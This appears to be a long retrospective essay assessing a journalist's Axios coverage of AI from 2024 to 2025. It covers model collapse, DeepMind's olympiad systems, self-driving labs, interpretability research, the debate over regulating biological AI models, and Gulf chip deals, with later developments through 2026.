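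Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the lowest rate was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. By autumn 2026 the lowest was 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). The company had changed the questions in between, and a model can lower its rate just by declining to answer more often, but the drop is large. These rates aren't directly comparable with the 2.5% to 5% that Snyder's story gave for the best chatbots of 2024, because her figures were for summarizing a supplied document, which is much easier than recalling facts.

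### From church towers to jackrabbits

The July 25 lead story (Axios, 2024) was about synthetic data, which is training data produced by AI instead of people. Good human writing is expensive and limited, so companies including Meta, Google and Anthropic had begun to train models partly on the output of other models. Snyder reported on a paper that showed how this could go wrong.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write a continuation of each passage, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for several generations. Performance got worse as errors accumulated, which they called model collapse.

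Snyder chose a memorable example from the paper, in which the researchers prompted each generation of the model with the same passage about medieval church towers. By the fifth generation the model was producing a long list of languages, and by the ninth it was writing about black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed, red-tailed and yellow-tailed jackrabbits. But even the first generation, trained on real articles, wasn't very good, and wrote of an 18th-century church that dated from the late 19th century. The model, OPT-125m, has 125 million parameters, while some of the models in Snyder's December 2023 story had more than 100 billion. She didn't give its size, and a reader would probably have imagined something more like ChatGPT.

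She explained, briefly and correctly, that this happens because a model first loses information about things that rarely appear in its training data. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 1,000 passages, and a model writes 1,000 passages to train its successor. There is about a 37% chance that none contains the fact. If none does, neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proved that in a simple mathematical version of the process, variety eventually disappears. Shumailov told Snyder that the losses would mainly affect "minority data", such as text in less common languages.

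In a second version of the experiment, the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original human-written data into each new round of training. Snyder wrote that performance then "didn't suffer", which slightly overstates the paper's finding of "only minor degradation". The 10% probably did help, but the models that got it also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

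### Replacing data or adding to it

The main objection to the paper is that developers don't discard their old data. In the first version of the experiment, each synthetic dataset replaced the one before it, so the new training data for later models contained no human writing. The mathematics is based on the same assumption, that each generation learns only from the latest model's output. (*Nature* originally printed this assumption with the wrong symbols, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues corrected in *Author Correction* (2025).) Yet the paper's diagram of the process shows new data being added to the old, and according to its caption, this is what happens on the internet.

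If developers add synthetic text to the old data instead of replacing it, rare facts don't vanish, because the passages that contain them are still there. The human share of the text does shrink, to half after one round and a tenth after nine if each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start. But errors don't build on one another without limit, because every new model still learns from the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues had made this argument in April 2024, in response to an earlier version of the paper. In their experiments, errors kept growing when new data replaced the old but leveled off when it was added to the old.

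This is a good answer to the prediction that models will end up producing gibberish, but it is less reassuring about new information. A model in 2030 will need to learn about events of the late 2020s, which old archives don't cover. If other models write most of the text about those events, developers will still have to find the part written by people, which Shumailov told Snyder was difficult.

Snyder did not mention the objection, though it was three months old. She called the experiment's scenario "extreme yet valid, given the state of the web", which is a generous description because the human writing disappears in the experiment. She presented the 10% result near the end as an intriguing extra, although it was the paper's best evidence that collapse is avoidable.

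She quoted two outside researchers to balance the story. Sara Hooker, who had also appeared in the story about small models, led a lab at Cohere that had used carefully selected synthetic data to cut a model's toxic responses by up to 40%. Hooker said it was "very far from decided" whether synthetic data could represent the breadth of human experience, or produce a model better than the best existing one. Vyas Sekar, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon, called synthetic data "amazingly useful" but expected trouble for anyone who used it indiscriminately.

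Together, they gave readers a fair idea of the general debate, but neither addressed the narrower dispute about whether the experiment resembled real training, at least in what Snyder quoted. Hooker was uncertain about how much synthetic data can achieve, not about whether it makes models collapse, but a reader could easily have taken her remark to mean that collapse was as likely as not.

Researchers still disagree about how serious the danger is. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, for instance, describes collapse as something even a tiny share of synthetic data can trigger. That is hard to reconcile with the progress of commercial models, which have improved a great deal since 2024 even though their developers were already using synthetic data then. The most likely explanation is that developers select their training data, as Sekar advised.

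### A silver medal in mathematics

Snyder's next item that day covered a case where synthetic data had worked well. Two DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high school students. Each problem is worth seven points, so they scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

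AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and failed on two in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. To train it, DeepMind had a version of its Gemini model translate a million problems from English into Lean. AlphaProof then tried to solve them by trial and error and learned from the attempts that worked. Snyder called Lean a programming language but didn't explain why DeepMind used it. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, so only valid proofs go back into the training data. This is a large part of why AlphaProof could learn from its own output without the decline that Shumailov and colleagues had seen in their experiment, where nothing removed the mistakes.

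AlphaGeometry 2, which DeepMind trained on synthetic data, solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Snyder wrote that it could solve 83% of olympiad problems from the past 25 years, up from 53% for its predecessor. She should have written "geometry problems", since the system handles only geometry.

The comparison with human medalists needs some care. AlphaProof took minutes on one problem but up to three days on others, and Snyder pointed out that students get two sessions of four and a half hours. She didn't mention that people had translated the problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof began, which DeepMind disclosed in its announcement. The company also named two outside mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, who had scored the solutions.

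Snyder attributed everything about the systems' performance to DeepMind and named only one person, the DeepMind engineer Thomas Hubert, who had spoken at a press briefing. She included no outside voices, though the lead story had two. The result was sound, so the omission did little harm to the accuracy of her account, but a mathematician could have told readers how hard the problems were and whether the proofs contained any interesting ideas.

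AI has since moved far beyond school competitions in mathematics. Models won olympiad gold in 2025, which even Gary Marcus, the critic from Snyder's 2019 story on brains, considered very difficult, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*. DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao then used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems from several branches of mathematics. In May 2026, a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart. The model solved it in one attempt and, unlike AlphaProof, didn't use Lean. By late 2026, AI was regularly producing new research-level mathematics. Scientists still disagree about whether the reasoning these models write out reflects how they reach their answers, but mathematicians can check a proof without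 resolving that question.

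## August 2024 to May 2025: how models work, biological risk and the last newsletter

Snyder opened the August 8, 2024, issue of *Axios Science* with a story on self-driving laboratories. In these laboratories, AI proposes a material, robots make and test it, and the AI uses the result to choose what to try next. AlphaProof could learn from its own attempts in a similar way because a computer checked every proof, whereas the laboratories rely on physical experiments.

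### Self-driving laboratories

Snyder reported that a new material takes an average of 20 years and $100 million to get from discovery to high-volume manufacturing. Milad Abolhasani, who works on self-driving labs at North Carolina State University, told her that they could make the process 100 to 1,000 times faster. Work that takes ten years or more might then take less than a few months and cost under $1 million.

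The evidence in the story is more modest. Abolhasani and his colleagues had used such a lab to improve catalytic reactions, and in five days it gave them more information than researchers typically get in six months. That makes the experiments about 36 times faster, but a company that wants to sell a new material also has to work out how to make it by the ton and build a factory, and faster experiments help much less with those steps.

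Reliability was the other problem. In 2023, Google DeepMind and the "A-Lab" at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had reported discovering and producing more than 40 new materials. Snyder noted in parentheses that a team of researchers had questioned the result, but she didn't give their reasons. The critics, who included the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave, argued that the lab had made no new materials. They thought that in many cases it had probably made a known compound in which different elements share the same positions at random, and that its software had misidentified this as a new, ordered compound. If they were right, the lab's weak point was checking what it had made, which is especially bad in a system that learns from its own measurements.

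Snyder gave more space to the engineering difficulties. Most self-driving labs were custom-built demonstrations that ran experiments chosen partly because they were easy to automate. They struggled with harsh conditions and multistep reactions, which Abolhasani called "real chemistry". They also had no standard hardware or software and far less training data than chatbots. But five labs around the world had shared AI-guided experiments and found 21 candidate materials for organic lasers.

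She presented the labs as an asset that countries were competing for, and noted that Canada was spending $200 million on them. Most of her sources wanted the United States to do more. They included Abolhasani, who builds the labs, and an adviser at the Department of Energy, which had made the labs a priority. It would have been useful to include one of the A-Lab's critics.

### Inside the black box

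Two weeks later, Snyder's August 22 lead covered researchers trying to find out how language models produce their answers. A slightly longer version opened AI+ the next day. Marissa Connor, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, told her that inputs and outputs alone were not enough to understand these models. Connor said that anyone who relies on one to diagnose patients needs to know why it gave a particular output.

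A model is a black box because nobody knows what most of the billions of numbers inside it mean, even though its developer can read every one. Snyder introduced the problem by contrasting ordinary programs, which give the same output every time, with models that can give several answers to one question. The contrast is accurate, but it doesn't explain why models are black boxes, because a model is just as hard to understand after a developer removes nearly all of the randomness.

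Researchers had tried to read individual neurons, but many seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They therefore looked for features, patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a recognizable concept. Snyder explained this much, but not how anyone finds them. The usual tool is a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity of one layer, a long list of numbers *x*, and learns to approximate it as a sum:

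*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern across the layer's neurons, each *f* is that pattern's current strength, and *b* is a constant. Training favors sums that are accurate but use few patterns, so nearly every *f* is zero for any one piece of text. Researchers then collect the passages in which a given pattern is strongest. If all the passages concern Albert Einstein, the researchers have found an Einstein feature. This was one of Snyder's examples from Anthropic's study of its Claude Sonnet model.

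To test whether a feature affects the answer, researchers set its strength to a chosen value, *c*. This adds (*c* − *f*)*d* to the layer's activity, and the rest of the network runs as usual. Snyder reported that Claude's responses changed when Anthropic did this, but she gave no example. In the best-known example, the researchers set a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum, and Claude began to say that it was the bridge. An experiment like this is stronger evidence than a list of matching passages because it shows that the feature influences what the model writes.

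Anthropic also found that related features lie near one another. The feature for "inner conflict" was close to features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and catch-22s.

OpenAI had studied a layer near the end of GPT-4 and, in Snyder's words, "found 16 million features". Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope covered 30 million, across all the layers of a version of its Gemma model. Before training an autoencoder, researchers decide how many patterns it may learn, so these numbers are not counts of the concepts in each model. DeepMind's total also combines hundreds of autoencoders, many of which learned overlapping features, so its larger number does not mean that Gemma contains more concepts than GPT-4.

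Her main caveat was that OpenAI and Anthropic had examined only a slice of each model and captured a fraction of its concepts. The AI+ version, from Axios (2024), added that OpenAI found many features hard to interpret because they had no clear pattern or activated for no apparent reason. More tellingly, OpenAI had also disclosed that when it replaced the layer's real activity with the autoencoder's approximation, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power, so the autoencoder had evidently left out something important.

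The story's larger idea came from Peter Lee, the president of Microsoft Research, who told Snyder that generative AI had given scientists another "inexplicable middle" like the one in biology. Biologists understand the chemistry of DNA and can describe how animals behave, but much of what happens in between is still mysterious. In AI+, Lee asked why a model that can't recognize jokes suddenly can once it reaches a certain size. The jump may be partly an effect of the test, since all-or-nothing scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Lee also said that evaluating a model was "as mysterious as how to evaluate a human being". But researchers can rerun a model thousands of times and change one feature at a time, which they can't do with a person.

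### Interpretability since 2024

Researchers soon went from finding single features to tracing how features work together. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model took an intermediate step instead of recalling a memorized sentence. However, the method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

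Features proved less useful for some practical tasks. In early 2025, a DeepMind team reported that a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, so the team made the autoencoders a lower priority.

Newer models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning doesn't necessarily explain the answer. Quanta Magazine (2026) described a 2025 experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not suffer. When the lab trained a model only on correct reasoning, it still sometimes wrote invalid steps and then gave the right answer. The experiment covered one kind of task, so it doesn't show that written reasoning never affects the answer.

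In late 2026, researchers reopened the question of whether they needed features at all. Nick Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that individual neurons are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function if positive and negative activity are counted separately. A neuron that signals one thing when its value is high and another when it is negative would seem to have no clear function if the two were counted together.

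*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026) reported a related result, that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute one concept in a recipe and another in a legal contract. If both results hold for larger models, researchers may be able to interpret much of a network without training a second one to translate it. They would still have to work out how millions of neurons combine to produce an answer.

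### A dispute over biological weapons

Snyder's second item on August 22 covered a disagreement about whether governments should regulate AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, the research organization RAND and others had argued that the language models available then did not increase the risk. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefense program at George Mason University, thought people misunderstood how much AI could do. She said at an event in Washington that producing such weapons is "very complex, very complicated". She wanted researchers to understand what AI models for biology could do before governments regulated them.

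Anita Cicero, deputy director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, replied that people should listen to AI developers about what the next generation might do. In an article in *Science* that day, she and her co-authors proposed that governments require developers to evaluate certain biological models before release. The rule would cover models trained on sensitive biological data, or trained with a lot of computing power on large amounts of biological data. It would apply to private companies as well as federally funded researchers.

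They also wanted a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar molecules to screen customers and orders. Tom Inglesby, who directs the same center, told Snyder that the United States and other leading countries had a responsibility to set up their own governance systems.

The item mixes two kinds of AI. The reassuring research from OpenAI and RAND was about language models, which might help a person find and follow instructions. The proposal in *Science* was about models trained on biological data, like the DNA models Snyder had covered in 2023, which might help design something new. Evidence that a chatbot adds little risk is therefore little help in deciding whether a biological model should be evaluated.

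The two camps were also closer than Snyder's label "Friction point" suggests. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley wanted better knowledge of what the models can do, and a mandatory evaluation is one way to get it. They disagreed mainly about who should bear the consequences of waiting. The public is harmed if governments wait and the risk is real, while scientists lose time on useful research if governments act early and the risk is small. Cicero and her co-authors tried to reduce that lost time by limiting their rule to the models that worried them most.

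Later evidence gives each side some support. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view that laboratory work is hard to learn from instructions. But the trial could have missed a small effect, and it didn't cover trained biologists or the much stronger models that followed.

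Anthropic's judgments moved closer to Cicero's view. In September 2026 the company treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds, for known types of chemical and biological weapons. Two months later it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that judgment in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump. Treating a model as past a threshold is a precaution and doesn't show that the model has made an attack more likely. These judgments also concern general-purpose models, so they don't settle what to do about specialized biological ones.

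### The farewell edition

Snyder ended *Axios Science* on September 5, 2024, with a list of what she would keep watching, starting with AI. "No doubt AI is advancing", she wrote, but there were "massive gaps" between existing systems and a human-like artificial intelligence. Filling them would take "some combination of better algorithms, computing power and theory". She also saw big questions about how the systems work and how to tell whether people can trust them with important decisions.

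This was a fair description in September 2024. She didn't say what the gaps were or how long they might last, so the statement is hard to prove wrong, but many readers probably expected the gaps to last longer than they did. A week later OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By September 2026, according to Allen (2026) in *Axios AM*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was saying that the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as AGI.

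Brockman had a product to promote, and AGI has no agreed definition. The Remote Labor Index is a more concrete test. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced the index and found that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. For work on a computer, "massive" no longer seems the right word, though the best model in that comparison still failed on more than half of the projects.

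Snyder's three ingredients have contributed unequally. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most recent gains had come from better algorithms, while computing power remained perhaps the most important resource for research. Theory has lagged behind. In the column that reported Brockman's remark, Allen and Jim VandeHei wrote that the leading companies admit they don't fully understand their models. Snyder's questions about how the systems work and when to trust them therefore remain more relevant than her remark about the gaps.

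### After the newsletter

Snyder told subscribers she would keep writing about science. A month later, Axios' *AI gets its Nobel moment* (2024) covered the prizes for Geoffrey Hinton and John Hopfield in physics and for Demis Hassabis, John Jumper and David Baker in chemistry. Snyder probably wrote the article, which has no byline, because its writer recalls what Hassabis "told me last year" and Snyder had interviewed him in 2023. In the article, Hassabis said that people still had to ask the question and develop the hypothesis, and that AI "just sort of analyses data right now". He was right to limit the claim to the present, since AI was producing new research mathematics within two years.

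That November, DeepMind and the Royal Society hosted a forum of researchers in London. Prowly's *Media Database* credits Snyder with Axios' report from the event, *AI's scientific path to trust* (2024). Google executives hoped that useful discoveries would win people's trust in AI. Alison Noble, a biomedical engineer at Oxford, warned that the field was moving so fast that it had to recommit to basics such as reproducing results.

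Denis Newman-Griffis of Sheffield University objected to sentences like "AI discovered new protein structures", which leave out the people who designed the algorithm, chose the data and interpreted the output, and make AI seem impossible to control. This criticism was useful for a reporter to print because science headlines often use such sentences.

Snyder's AI reporting then became more political. On January 17, 2025, AI+ led with a story about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose V3 model performed nearly as well as leading American ones. Another newsletter that day from Axios (2025) credited the reporting to Scott Rosenberg and Snyder. They argued that American limits on chip exports may have preserved a short American lead while pushing Chinese companies to work more efficiently. DeepSeek had trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a weaker version of an existing chip. The United States barred exports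 of the stronger chip to China in 2022 and of the H800 in 2023.

Axios' *China's AI keeps getting better — and cheaper* (2025) compared the $5.6 million that DeepSeek said it had spent on training V3 with the hundreds of millions that American companies had reportedly spent to "build and train" their models. V3 was impressively cheap, but the comparison overstates the difference because DeepSeek's figure covered only the final training run and left out the earlier research and experiments.

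In their one sentence on reasoning models, Rosenberg and Snyder wrote that V3 and OpenAI's new "reasoning" model, o3, had lent weight to claims that AGI was close, but that plenty of observers were skeptical. They didn't explain what a reasoning model does or give any of o3's results. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, three days later. A week after that, Axios' *Stunning breakthroughs from China's DeepSeek AI alarm U.S. rivals* (2025) described Silicon Valley as stunned, so the earlier story had been well timed. The price competition continued, and in the summer of 2026 DeepSeek released a coding model that cost pennies for large amounts of code, according to Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026).

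In the spring of 2025, Snyder also wrote about cuts to American science agencies and a study that found that 25 of 42 top AI companies had at least one immigrant founder. The latest stories on her Axios author page are from that May, when President Trump visited the Gulf. In *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), she reported that Nvidia would send 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, for a 500-megawatt data center. The administration was reportedly considering a deal that would allow the United Arab Emirates to receive more than a million chips.

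She warned that the announcements lacked detail. In the Saudi case, for example, most of the planned capacity was unexplained. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 18,000 chips would use about 36 megawatts, less than a tenth of the total. It was also unclear who would have access to the chips.

Snyder's sources worried that China might soon gain access to American chips through Gulf states that trade heavily with it, and that subsidies might draw American data centers abroad in the longer term. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior adviser to RAND, expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the region, but asked how much control they would have over equipment "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Snyder also quoted a National Security Council spokesman, who said that leading the world in AI and keeping the technology from adversaries were compatible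 goals.

The last story on the page, dated May 18, is *Trump's Gulf gamble*. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* lists Dave Lawler as her co-author in a footnote. The deals took longer than the announcements implied. They stalled over the summer, and in October the Commerce Department reportedly let Nvidia begin exporting chips to American customers in the Emirates, according to AGSI's *Renewed Indications of U.S.-Gulf AI Alignment*. Later that year, Saudi Arabia won final approval to import tens of thousands of advanced chips, the Middle East Institute reported.
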